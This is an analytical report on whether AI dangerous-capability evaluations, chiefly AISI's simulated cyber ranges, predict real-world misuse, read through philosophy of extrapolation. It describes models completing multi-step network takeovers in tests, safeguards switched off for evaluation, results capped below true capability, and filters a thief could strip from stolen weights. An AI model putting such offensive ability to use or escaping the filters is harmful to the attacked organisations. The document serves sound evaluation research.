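# Do AI capability evaluations predict deployment? The regress of showing that test and deployment are alike

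## What a capability evaluation is asked to show

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful, such as breaking into a company's computer network or making a biological weapon. Evaluators run it under safe, artificial conditions. For example, they have the model attack a simulated network or answer questions about laboratory procedures, and they record how well it does. The result matters mainly for what one might infer from it about real use and misuse.

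AI developers and governments both run such tests. Since 2023, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the ability of models to carry out cyberattacks, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also covers chemistry, biology and the ability to work through long software tasks unaided. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that developers and regulators use capability evaluations to determine whether a system is safe to deploy. Governments also base advice on them. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that after one AISI result in December 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told businesses to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. If an evaluation gives the wrong answer, a developer may release a model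 that it should have held back, or withhold one that would have done no harm.

The test conditions are the tasks, tools, prompts, safeguards and surroundings under which evaluators study the model. The target conditions, or "deployment" for short, are the circumstances of real use or misuse that the evaluation is meant to inform people about. An extrapolation is an inference from what happened under the test conditions to what would happen under the target conditions. A result has external validity to the degree that it holds outside the conditions that produced it.

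### Capability, performance and propensity

A model's performance is what it did on the test, meaning the steps it completed with a particular prompt, set of tools and budget. Its capability is the most it could be made to do. Trying to reach that level through better prompting, better tools or further training is called elicitation. An evaluator observes only the performance.

A model's test results can fall far short of what it can do, and sometimes evaluators create this gap on purpose. For one set of short cyber tasks, AISI allows a model only 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The cap keeps results comparable from one year to the next. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that the capped results also understate what the models can do, and that without the cap the newest models succeed so often that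 the measure stops working.

Propensity, which is what a model tends to do when the choice is its own, is different from capability. In its cyber tests, AISI explicitly directs the model to attack and gives it network access for that purpose, so a successful attack is no evidence that the model would attack anyone unprompted. This suits a test of capability, since a criminal who uses the model will supply the aim himself. Propensity affects a capability measurement only when the model does less on a test than it could.

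### The Last Ones

AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones" is a good example because it is concrete and AISI has been candid about its limits. It is a cyber range, a mock computer network built to be attacked. AISI's earlier tests, known as capture-the-flag challenges, examine one skill at a time by having the model find a weakness in a single system and retrieve a hidden string of text. A real intrusion takes dozens of such steps in sequence across many machines, so AISI built The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of a corporate network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them.

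In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to reach the end. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at that limit. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

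The test leaves out a lot. The network has no active defenders and little defensive software, and the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended enterprise systems once it has access to the network, but could not say for sure whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the research organisation RAND, makes the same criticism of cyber evaluations in general and calls for test environments with active defenders.

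AISI has since built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports on the hardest so far, which has stronger security controls and no route to compromise that its builders planted on purpose. The results up to that date are these:

| Range | Model | Attempts that reached the end |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (April 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
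| The Last Ones (May 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (May 2026) | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (April 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview | none |
| Cooling Tower (May 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (December 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |
| Zero Energy (December 2026) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy (December 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |

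Zero Energy closes some of the gaps in The Last Ones but leaves others open. It runs automated protection on its machines, but no human or AI security team responds to intrusions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI also switched off one of Windows' defences for technical reasons, and that the network has no real users or cloud services, unlike most companies' networks today. AISI disabled the models' own safeguards for the test, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to hack their way to. However, the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, the NCSC's Peter Haigh observed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

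### What follows from three successes in ten

Psychologists have long had to justify drawing conclusions about a person from a test score, and they call the study of such inferences validity theory. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt it to machine learning. In their scheme, a measurement together with certain assumptions yields an inference, and more ambitious inferences need more assumptions. They develop the scheme on an image recognition benchmark and a competition to predict teenagers' life outcomes. The application to a cyber range below is this report's reconstruction.

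Generalization, the most modest inference in the scheme, goes from the score on a sample to the score one would expect on an endless supply of the same material. It holds if the test material is independent of the model (the model has not trained on it, for instance), if the items are a random sample from one population, and if there are enough of them. For The Last Ones, the corresponding inference is from ten runs to further runs of the same range with the same model, tools and budget. With ten runs, the usual 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes and about 26% to 88% for 6. These intervals overlap so much that the counts alone are weak evidence that the newer Mythos Preview is better at this range than the older one, though a thousand runs would settle the question.

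Ten runs of The Last Ones would show how the model's behaviour varies on one network, but little else. All ten are attempts at the same item, so they don't sample the variation among networks. In an image benchmark, each item is a new picture, so a larger sample covers more of the subject.

Freiesleben and Zezulka's next inference is from performance on one test to performance on other relevant tests. They call this "extrapolation", but this report uses that word for the step to deployment, so it calls this inference "transfer to other tests". Transfer requires performance to stay much the same when the problem, the data and the scoring method change, and often it does not. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an experiment in which researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored about 11%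 to 14% worse on the new pictures, although their ranking hardly changed. A stable ranking is enough for tracking progress in the field, but it is much less useful for deciding on a release, because the danger depends on whether an attack succeeds, not on which model ranks first. AISI's own ranges show that transfer can fail. In April, a reader who saw Mythos Preview's score on The Last Ones might have expected it to complete the other range, Cooling Tower, at least occasionally, but it never did.

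The third inference, conceptualization, goes from success on a set of tests to ability at the task in general, in this case from success on ranges to skill at attacking corporate networks. The evidence for it is partly argument. The tests must capture what is essential to the task, their material must represent the kinds of case the task includes, and the score must reflect success at the task. The Last Ones meets the first condition reasonably well, because it requires a long chain of dependent steps. It meets the second poorly, because it is one small network. It is doubtful that it meets the third, because a run in which the model takes over the network while tripping every alarm counts the same as a stealthy one.

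AISI's full reading of one of its results is that a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of a given length, "so long as they are similar to those in our narrow cyber suite". The condition is honest, but it is hard to apply because the sentence gives no way of telling which tasks are similar.

None of these inferences yet concerns harm in the world. Freiesleben and Zezulka go on to inferences about the limits of what anyone could predict and about whether to act on a score, but their scheme does not centre on the step from tests to harm. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, that step is the main purpose. Even a model that is good at attacking networks in general does no damage until someone has obtained it, bypassed its safeguards, gained initial access to a victim's network and evaded its defenders. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*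 quotes a passage in which AISI named barriers of this kind in connection with Zero Energy. The step to harm also involves uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than with the other means they have. AISI did not measure that for a human attacker on Zero Energy. Carro and colleagues distinguish capability evaluations from studies of real-world impact, which usually involve human subjects and treat the AI system's help as an intervention whose effect researchers have to measure.

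A little algebra shows why repetition cannot stand in for these further steps. Let $p_T$ be the chance that the model takes over the network in one attempt under test conditions, $p_D$ the chance that a comparable attack succeeds in deployment, and $\hat{p}$ the share of test runs that succeeded. The error one makes by using the test result as a forecast of deployment has two parts:

$$\hat{p} - p_D = (\hat{p} - p_T) + (p_T - p_D)$$

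The first part is sampling error, which is typically about $\sqrt{p_T(1-p_T)/n}$ for $n$ runs. If the true rate is 30%, that is about 14 percentage points with ten runs and 1.4 with a thousand. The second part is the difference between the test and deployment, which does not depend on $n$. Suppose real security teams would stop half of the attacks that succeed on the range, so that $p_D$ is 15%. The interval from ten runs, 7% to 65%, includes that value, but a thousand runs with 300 successes narrow the interval to 27% to 33%, which excludes it. The extra runs would make someone who treated the interval as an estimate of $p_D$ more confident in a wrong estimate.

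### "The model can" and "the model cannot"

People use evaluations to support two sorts of claim, which need different evidence. "The model can take over a network like this one" is an existence claim. One genuine success establishes it for the test conditions, and the seven failures out of ten do not refute it. Engadget reports that AISI describes its Zero Energy results in this sense, as showing minimum capabilities and not upper limits. To extend the claim to deployment, one has to rule out that the success depended on something that made the test easier than real conditions, most obviously the missing defenders, but also perhaps the misconfigured router. In remarks printed by Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

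The claim that a model cannot do something covers every way of using it, with whatever prompts, tools, budget and human help a determined person might find. It takes many failures to support such a claim. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible, at the 95% level used above, with a success rate as high as 31% under the same conditions, and other conditions may be more favourable. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on operational technology, the machinery that controls industrial plant. But AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections, so its failure did not necessarily show that it was weak at attacking industrial systems. A month later the newer version finished the range three times. GPT-5.6 Sol's lack of success on Zero Energy calls for the same caution, because AISI thinks, according to Help Net Security,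 that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human operator could improve results.

Freiesleben and Zezulka's second case is similar, although they do not draw the comparison. In the Fragile Families Challenge, participants submitted 160 models to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out, and all the models did badly. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that this would show life outcomes to be unpredictable only if other explanations were ruled out first, such as too little data, too narrow a range of methods, or relevant facts that nobody had measured. They find that the competition did not rule these out. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the corresponding explanation is weak elicitation, so an evaluator who reports that a model cannot do something should also report how hard people tried to get it to do so.

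The same difference between test and deployment can therefore undermine one claim without affecting the other. The absence of defenders weakens the case for "can" but not for "cannot", since a model that fails against an undefended network is unlikely to do better against a guarded one. A tight token budget weakens the case for "cannot" but not for "can". To judge either claim, an evaluator needs to know what the differences are and how each affects the result. That seems to require knowledge of deployment, which the test was supposed to provide. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this predicament the extrapolator's circle.

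## Why validating an evaluation leads to a regress

The extrapolator's circle began as an objection to animal experiments. Toxicologists give a substance to rats to learn whether it would harm people. This works only if rats and people process the substance in much the same way. In *Causal Disanalogy I*, a chapter of *Brute Science*, LaFollette and Shanks (1996) asked how a researcher could know that this is true.

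LaFollette and Shanks start with three conditions for an argument by causal analogy. The animal and the human must share some properties, those properties must be causes or effects of the reaction under study, and no other difference between the species may affect that reaction. They think the last condition is the hard one, because species often evolve different mechanisms for the same function. Humans, for example, excrete ammonia by turning it into urea and flushing it out with a lot of water. Birds could not easily carry that much water in flight, so they turn the ammonia into semisolid uric acid. Someone who knew only that both excrete ammonia would know very little about how. Researchers could be confident that no such difference matters only after extensive controlled tests on humans, but they value animal tests mainly because they expect them to replace human ones.

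LaFollette and Shanks claim that nobody knows beforehand whether animal results will differ from human results, not that they always do. They add that an experiment can itself create differences, which they call intervention disanalogies. For example, laboratory rats almost certainly take in a toxin by a different route from people. AISI's Zero Energy range has differences of this kind, such as the Windows defence that AISI switched off.

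Daniel Steel named the problem in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008), which Trott quotes at length in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Steel reports that critics of animal research present it as a vicious circle, in which "establishing the suitability of the model would require already possessing detailed knowledge" of the target, so anyone who could justify the extrapolation would not need it. (Steel's "model" is the rat, or whatever else researchers study in place of the target. The term "test case" avoids confusion with AI models.) Steel himself asks for an explanation of how researchers could tell that the test case and the target are "similar in causally relevant respects without already knowing the causal relationship ...".

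If the critics are right, extrapolation is pointless in principle. Steel's version instead requires a method to work from partial information about the target, which a good method might do. *Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009), a review of Steel's book, explains that he also requires the method to work when the test case and the target differ in relevant ways.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, uses a small example to show how easily a method can fail the first of these standards. Suppose an experiment in one population shows that X causes Y through an intermediate step, Z. To check that the mechanism is the same in a second population, a researcher might find out whether X causes Z and Z causes Y there. But a researcher who knows both already knows that X causes Y in the second population, so the experiment in the first population adds nothing.

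### The argument for capability evaluations

None of these philosophers was writing about dangerous-capability evaluations, so the version below is a reconstruction. Trott did come to Steel's book through problems in research on language models, but the case he raises is their use as stand-ins for human minds. Applied to capability evaluations, the argument has four premises:

1. An evaluation result supports a claim about deployment only if the test and deployment are alike in the respects that affect the outcome.
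2. To know which respects those are, and whether the test and deployment are alike in them, an evaluator must know what causes or prevents the outcome in deployment.
3. The evaluator cannot learn this by observing deployment, because the outcome is harmful, rare or not yet possible.
4. Whatever the evaluator does instead of observing deployment is another test, under conditions that again differ from deployment.

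An evaluator who accepts all four premises can never finish justifying the inference from the test to deployment. If she sets aside the third premise and looks at deployment, she is in Steel's circle, because the evidence she needs from deployment would already answer her question. If she runs another test, the first premise applies to that test too, so she needs a further check that it resembles deployment. This series of checks is the similarity regress.

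The argument doesn't show that the test and deployment differ, or that any particular result is wrong. A range might match real networks perfectly even if no one can show that it does.

According to Russo, Steel argues that researchers do not escape the circle by treating likeness as an ordinary empirical hypothesis to be tested, as the philosopher Francesco Guala proposed for experiments in economics. Trott explains that people usually study a test case because they cannot run the decisive test on the target.

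The third premise gives three reasons, of different strength, why deployment is out of reach. Harm is an ethical obstacle, and rarity means that evidence accumulates slowly. If the outcome is not yet possible, there is no evidence of it to collect. Khosrowi explains the consequences of this by separating attributive extrapolation, which looks for the cause of something that has already happened, from predictive extrapolation, which concerns an intervention not yet tried in the target. Steel's main example is attributive. People had already eaten food contaminated with aflatoxins, poisons made by mould, and some had developed liver cancer. Researchers wanted to know whether the aflatoxins had caused the cancer.

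Khosrowi illustrates the problem of prediction with a programme that gives out free insecticide-treated bed nets. The nets reduce malaria in one population only because people there hang them properly, and in some places people have used such nets for fishing. In a region where nobody has received a net yet, everyone has zero nets and zero hung nets, so a researcher's records from there, however many, contain no variation that could show what people would do with nets if they had them.

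An evaluation before release is predictive in this sense, because incident statistics contain no attacks by criminals using the new model. Evidence from attacks with earlier models might help, but only if the new model works through the same mechanisms. Khosrowi considers a similar argument about social programmes and finds that such assumptions are about as hard to support as the ones they would replace.

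### Two turns with The Last Ones

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview took over the network in The Last Ones, a cyber range with no defenders, in 3 of 10 attempts. Whether a criminal using the model would succeed about as often once inside a small company's network depends partly on how often the staff of such companies notice an intrusion and stop it in time. The range is a good guide in this respect if they almost never do, but a poor one if they stop half of the attacks.

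The evaluator could try to settle this by counting how often criminals succeed when they use the model against small companies, but this is circular. There are no such attacks to count before release, and after enough of them the count itself gives the success rate, so nobody needs The Last Ones to estimate it.

She could instead run another test, of the kind RAND recommends, in which a hired security team guards a copy of the network while the model attacks again. Suppose the team stops only one in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. She can conclude that real defenders make little difference only if the team detects intrusions about as well as a company's own staff. The team knows that an exercise is under way, which should make it more alert than the staff, but it is also new to the network, so it may miss oddities that they would spot at once. These differences push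 the result in opposite directions, and to tell which is larger she needs to know how well real staff detect intrusions, which is what she was trying to find out.

In the second turn, she persuades a real company to let the model attack its network without warning the staff. This time the defenders know their network and aren't expecting an attack. But a company that volunteers for this probably has more faith in its security than most. Its lawyers will also forbid the most destructive steps, such as encrypting the company's files, and staff may be most likely to notice those steps. To learn whether either difference changes the result, she would need to know what happens at companies that didn't volunteer and when attackers take the forbidden steps. She could design a third exercise to find out, but it would have gaps of its own.

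The evaluator does learn something at each turn, and some simple arithmetic shows that an endless series of checks need not leave her with nothing. Let $p_0$ be the probability that the range is enough like deployment, $p_1$ the probability that the first check on it is sound, $p_2$ the probability that the check on that check is sound, and so on. Suppose each check comes out favourably. Suppose also that what it supports is 90% likely to be true if the check is sound and 30% likely if it is not. Then

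$$p_k = 0.9\,p_{k+1} + 0.3\,(1 - p_{k+1}) = 0.3 + 0.6\,p_{k+1}$$

After five checks, $p_0$ lies between 0.69 and 0.77, whether or not the fifth check is sound. Each check matters less to the original question than the one before it, so the evaluator could stop after a few without losing much.

The 90% and the 30% describe how well exercises of this sort track real attacks, and someone who has never observed real attacks has no evident way to estimate either figure. The second premise, that judging likeness takes knowledge of the target, is therefore a bigger problem than the length of the series.

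### Assuming likeness by default

Scientists often skip all this and assume that a result carries over unless they have a reason to think otherwise. Steel calls this simple induction. It usually relies on a general relationship between the test case and the target, such as being related species or, for a cyber range, both being corporate networks.

As Trott presents it, Steel's objection to simple induction is that the rule permits extrapolation most freely where researchers know least, because the less they know about a target, the fewer relevant differences they are aware of. An evaluator who had never asked how companies detect intruders would have no specific reason to doubt that results on The Last Ones carry over to deployment, whereas one who had spent years in a security team would have many. By this rule the first evaluator is better placed to extrapolate, which is absurd. The rule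 also offers no guidance once somebody has found a difference.

Reiss (2018) argues in *Against external validity* that a rule of extrapolating unless there is reason for doubt depends on what counts as a reason. If any difference counts, the rule never permits an inference, because there are always differences. If only a compelling reason counts, the rule permits many bad inferences, because researchers can rarely prove beforehand that a difference matters. Reiss allows that some effects are so large that differences hardly affect them. For example, we don't need a new trial to know that parachutes would help a different group of people survive a fall.

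Simple induction can also support contradictory conclusions. Aflatoxins cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find the same effect in mice. Both species are related to humans, so one could conclude from the rats that aflatoxins are dangerous to people, or from the mice that they are not. Mythos Preview's April results on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower conflict in the same way, and each range arguably resembles a real corporate network.

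A default assumption is useful in practice because developers have to decide about a release even when the evidence is incomplete. But Trott asks why the default should be that the test and the target are alike rather than different. For a release decision, developers could choose whichever assumption would do less harm if it were wrong. The cautious choice is to assume that a model's success on a range would carry over to deployment, but that its failure might not. This is a sensible way to decide without knowing whether the test and the target are alike, but it gives no evidence about what would happen in deployment.

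### The human prediction behind a test score

Ordinary machine learning depends on a similar assumption. Developers typically train a model on part of their data, measure its accuracy on the rest, and deploy it if the accuracy is good enough. Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, point out that this involves two inductions. The model generalises from its training examples to new ones, and its developers predict that deployment data will resemble the test data. Spelda and Stritecky argue that the measured accuracy holds beyond the test set only if the developers' prediction is right.

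Spelda and Stritecky conclude that it is circular to justify the prediction with statistical learning theory, the mathematical theory of when trained models generalise. The theory covers only what Freiesleben and Zezulka call generalization. Grote, Genin and Sullivan stress in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that it guarantees nothing once deployment draws its cases from a different probability distribution, and whether deployment will do so is what the developers are trying to predict. Spelda and Stritecky add that the problem is most pressing where researchers have no access to the target, or where adversaries choose inputs to make the model fail. Misuse of a capable model raises the opposite worry, because a criminal wants the model to succeed and will look for conditions more favourable than the evaluator's.

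Spelda and Stritecky give up on proving that the human prediction is reliable and settle for a weaker aim that they take from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. His strategy combines the available methods of prediction and gives more weight to those that have done better so far. If there are $m$ methods and $n$ past rounds, and success runs from 0 to 1, the strategy's success rate falls short of the best method's by at most

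$$1.78\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}$$

This guarantee holds however the environment changes, because it compares the strategy only with the methods it draws on. If they are all bad, the strategy will be bad too. The guarantee also depends on having a record of outcomes. With five methods and a thousand observed outcomes, it limits the shortfall to about 7 percentage points, but with ten outcomes the limit is 71, which is close to no guarantee. Spelda and Stritecky were not discussing dangerous-capability evaluations, where outcomes are especially scarce and people hope never to observe many of the events they are predicting, such as a serious biological attack enabled by a new model.

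### How this differs from the experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins described a better-known regress after studying physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space and time. In the 1970s the physicists disagreed about whether anyone had detected any. Collins (2016), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, recalls that repeating the experiment could not settle the dispute, because nobody could tell whether the repetition had been done well. Doing an experiment well takes skills that people cannot fully write down, so the only sure sign of a competent experiment is that it gives the right result. To know the right result, the physicists had to know whether there were waves to detect, and for that they needed a good detector. Collins named this the experimenter's regress.

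He saw the problem when he compared gravitational-wave detectors with a type of laser he had studied earlier. In Times Higher Education's *My Eureka Moment*, he describes scientists who had followed the published circuit diagram down to the part numbers and still had a laser that would not work. It was always clear which lasers did work, because the beam made concrete smoke, but a gravitational-wave detector had no such sign of success.

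In Collins's case, the correct result is unknown. If the physicists had learned how many waves were reaching the Earth, they could have told the good detectors from the bad. In the similarity regress, everyone can agree on the result and on the quality of the test. AISI knows whether Mythos Preview took over the simulated network. The unknown is how closely the range resembles the companies it stands for, and even a faultless score would not show that. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) reports Allan Franklin's reply to Collins, which was that physicists can validate their instruments by calibration. Calibration would not resolve the similarity regress, because a perfectly calibrated range could still be unlike a company.

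Collins's regress appears in capability evaluations when a model fails. Success on a range shows that the elicitation was good enough, just as smoking concrete shows that a laser works. After a failure, the elicitation may have been too weak, and only a success could have ruled that out for certain. An evaluator who claims that a model cannot do something in deployment therefore has to deal with two regresses, one about whether the test was good enough and another about whether it resembles deployment.

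### Starting from the claim about deployment

Reiss thinks philosophers have made the problem harder by starting with the test case. He argues that people who ask whether a result has external validity assume they must first establish a claim about a test case and then extend it to the target. He would start with the claim about the target and ask what evidence would support it. That evidence may include results from test cases, but they have no special status.

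He supports this with arithmetic. Let $q$ be the probability that a study of the test case gives the truth about it, $r$ the probability that the step to the target is sound, and $p$ the probability that the best direct study of the target gives the truth. Going through the test case is worthwhile only if $rq > p$. If $r$ is 0.85 and $p$ is 0.7, then $q$ has to be above about 0.82. The rule is too simple in one respect, because an evaluator can both run a range and study how real companies detect intruders. But it does show that improving the test has limits, since if the step to deployment is only 50% likely to be sound, even a perfect range yields a probability of no more than 0.5 by this calculation.

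Reiss takes his examples from cancer research. In the 1970s, researchers found that vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, gave mice and rats a liver tumour called angiosarcoma. Doctors then found the same tumour in people exposed to the chemical. Angiosarcoma is so rare that other causes could hardly explain the link. The animal studies suggested a specific effect to look for, and the human evidence justified the conclusion that vinyl chloride causes the tumour in people. A cyber range might help in the same way if it revealed a characteristic attack pattern that investigators could look for in real intrusions. But they would find it only after an intrusion, which is too late for a decision about release.

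When human evidence is thin, Reiss relies on what he calls a bridge principle. The International Agency for Research on Cancer states that every known human carcinogen adequately tested in animals has caused cancer in at least one species. So if a substance causes cancer in people, we should expect a positive result in some animal. A positive result is therefore evidence that the substance causes cancer in people, and Reiss says it does not matter whether the animal is a good stand-in for a human.

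How much evidence a positive animal result provides depends on how often harmless substances also test positive, which the bridge principle does not specify. Suppose that 10% of the suspected substances are carcinogenic in humans and that all of these test positive. If 90% of the harmless ones also test positive, a positive result raises the probability that a substance is carcinogenic in humans from 10% to only 11%. If 20% of them do, the probability rises to 36%. Reiss accepts that a positive animal result alone does not justify a conclusion about people, since one still has to rule out other explanations. He notes that IARC rarely gives a substance a higher hazard rating because of animal evidence, and he thinks the reason is a lack of stronger bridge principles, which he leaves to a future paper.

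A cyber version of IARC's principle might be that any model able to take over a typical company's network can also complete The Last Ones. This is plausible because the range has no defenders. If it is true, failure on the range despite good elicitation is good evidence that a model can't take over such a network. Success is good evidence of that ability only if models that would fail against real companies usually fail on the range too. Checking this would require a record of how models had performed in both settings. IARC's principle rests on a list of substances already known to have caused cancer in people. The corresponding list for AI would consist of models that had already enabled serious attacks, and testing before release is meant to keep that list short.

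Reiss's advice still changes what an evaluator does. If she starts with the claim that criminals could use a model to take over small companies' networks, she will look for evidence about the companies' defences and the criminals' skills as well as the model's score. But when she uses the score, she has to explain why it bears on the claim, and any general rule she cites comes from past cases that may not resemble the new one.

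### Which premise each way out denies

Steel replies that judging likeness does not require full knowledge of the target. His method, comparative process tracing, compares the test case and the target only at the stages where they are likely to differ in ways that matter. Methods that adjust for known differences, or bound the effect of unknown ones, also work from partial knowledge, such as knowing that defenders never make an attack easier.

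Others argue that deployment can be partly observed in advance. Reiss remarks that researchers can usually learn something by studying a target directly, and Khosrowi suggests studying it in parts. Before anyone distributes bed nets in a region, researchers can test whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes and ask residents what they would do with a net. Khosrowi warns that residents may misjudge or misreport their own behaviour, so this evidence needs checking too. For a cyber evaluation, researchers could similarly measure how quickly small companies notice ordinary intrusions, without having the new model attack anyone. Once people are using the model, researchers can learn more about the target from trials and incident reports.

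People can sometimes make the target resemble the test. Guala's example is the United States government's 1994 sale of broadcasting licences. Economists had compared sets of auction rules in the laboratory, and the government then ran the real auction under the rules that had worked best there. An AI developer can do something similar by giving a model only to vetted customers, with the same tools and safeguards as in the evaluation. This fails if someone steals the model or gets around the safeguards, which are often the cases that a dangerous-capability evaluation is about.

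The remaining option is to deny that the test and deployment need to be alike at all. In *Evading Causal Disanalogy*, LaFollette and Shanks discuss researchers who hold that animal models can be scientifically valuable without sharing the causal mechanisms of human disease, a view summed up in the chapter's title as "It Just Works". Reiss's bridge principle is a more careful version of this view. Both rely on past successes, and one still has to argue that the next case is like the earlier ones. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's theory of capacities keeps more of the requirement that the settings be alike. They may differ in most respects, provided that the thing under study has a stable power that it carries from one to the other.

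## Reasoning from stable capacities

In *Predicting ‘It Will Work for Us’*, Cartwright uses "capacity" (or "tendency", after John Stuart Mill) to mean a stable power to contribute to an effect. Her example is a magnet lifting a pin off a table. The earth still pulls the pin down as it rises, and anyone who knows the strength of that pull can use it to predict what the pin would do near a weaker magnet. What happens in a setting depends on all the contributions there, so the same capacity can be at work in two places with opposite outcomes.

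Cartwright developed the theory in a 1989 book, *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement*, and later applied it to evidence for public policy. In her view, an experiment can help reveal a capacity, which people can then use to predict what will happen elsewhere. They usually can't assume that the effect will be the same size there.

### Capacities and support factors

Cartwright separates three claims that people often confuse: that something works somewhere, that it has a stable tendency to work, and that it will work for us. A randomised trial, which compares groups formed by chance, is good evidence for the first claim. Cartwright (2011) says a trial is no better a basis for generalising than knowing that the treatment worked in any other group of people under any other conditions.

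California's school reforms show how large the gap can be. Trials in Tennessee had found that children in smaller classes read better, so California cut its class sizes almost in half, but reading scores barely improved. On the widely accepted account, the state made the change everywhere within about a year, which doubled its need for teachers and classrooms and lowered the quality of both. Small classes still helped, but the drop in quality cancelled the benefit. Scores would presumably have fallen if California had lowered the quality without shrinking classes.

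Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, expresses the idea in a formula. For each individual,

$$Y = a + bX + W$$

where $Y$ is the outcome, $X$ is the cause under study, $a$ is a baseline, $W$ is the net contribution of all other causes, and $b$ is how much $X$ contributes for that individual. In an ideal trial where $X$ is 1 in one group and 0 in the other, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes equals the average of $b$.

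Cartwright argues that $b$ stands for the support factors, the further conditions that $X$ needs to contribute, so it isn't a fixed number. A Mexican programme, for example, paid mothers on condition that they used prenatal care and had their children's nutrition monitored. According to its founder, some countries that want to copy it don't have the clinics that mothers would need to visit. The average of $b$ is the same in two places only if each combination of support factors is equally common in both, or by coincidence, and Cartwright expects this to be rare.

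Suppose that access to an AI model adds 40 percentage points to the success rate of attackers who already have a foothold in a network and working tools, and adds nothing for anyone else. The same model would then produce an average gain of 40 points in a test where every participant has both, but 4 points among criminals if only one in ten has both.

Cartwright therefore objects to asking whether two settings are alike. The US Department of Education tells schools to look for successful trials in settings similar to their own, and she calls such advice vague, hard to follow and generally bad. To illustrate the difficulty, she cites a study of families who moved out of poor neighbourhoods. The researchers warned against applying their results to people unlike the participants, who lived in high-rise public housing in the mid-1990s, had some interest in moving and were organised enough to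 apply. Cartwright sees no system behind this list of traits. It leaves out where the cities were, for instance, and its items don't seem to be support factors.

Her *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013) replaces likeness with two requirements. The cause must be able to play the same role in both settings, and at least some individuals in the target must have the complete set of support factors. The words "some individuals" matter a great deal for misuse because a few capable attackers can do a lot of damage. In the invented example, the average gain is only 4 points, but one criminal in ten gains the full 40.

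### Ability as a disposition

A wine glass is fragile even while it sits in a cupboard. Philosophers call fragility a disposition because it is defined by what would happen under certain conditions. A model's capability is also a disposition, since people credit a model with skills even when it isn't using them.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from an old analysis of human ability, on which a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. Their version for AI is that a model can do a task if there are some background conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. The background conditions include the prompt, the tools and the settings for generating text, because Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its architecture and parameters alone (the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts).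 In simplified symbols, with $B$ for the background conditions and $\delta$ for the success rate that counts as reliable:

$$\text{the model can do the task} \iff \text{for some } B,\; P(\text{success} \mid \text{it tries}, B) \ge \delta$$

A model "tries" to do a task, in this sense, if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. This does not imply that the model has intentions. Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test for trying. The output should change when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. A model that is adding 23 and 34 gives a new answer if 23 becomes 24, and the same answer if the word "plus" replaces the sign. If the prompt also includes an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, the model gets the original sum right but still outputs 57 when 23 becomes 24. Its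 correct answer is no evidence that it can add, because it was not trying to add.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability similarly, as a success probability above a threshold within a fixed computing budget, to exclude lucky guesses. How high $\delta$ should be depends on the task. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful capabilities, people may worry if the model succeeds in any situation. A 30% success rate would be poor for an accountant, but a criminal who can make five independent attempts at that rate has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

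Something can also prevent a disposition from showing without removing it. A vase in bubble wrap is still fragile, and philosophers say that the wrapping masks its fragility. Harding and Sharadin apply this to content filters, which block harmful outputs before they reach the user. If a filter worked perfectly, the model and filter together would lack the harmful ability, but the model alone would keep it. Anyone who stole the parameters could run the model without the filter and use that ability.

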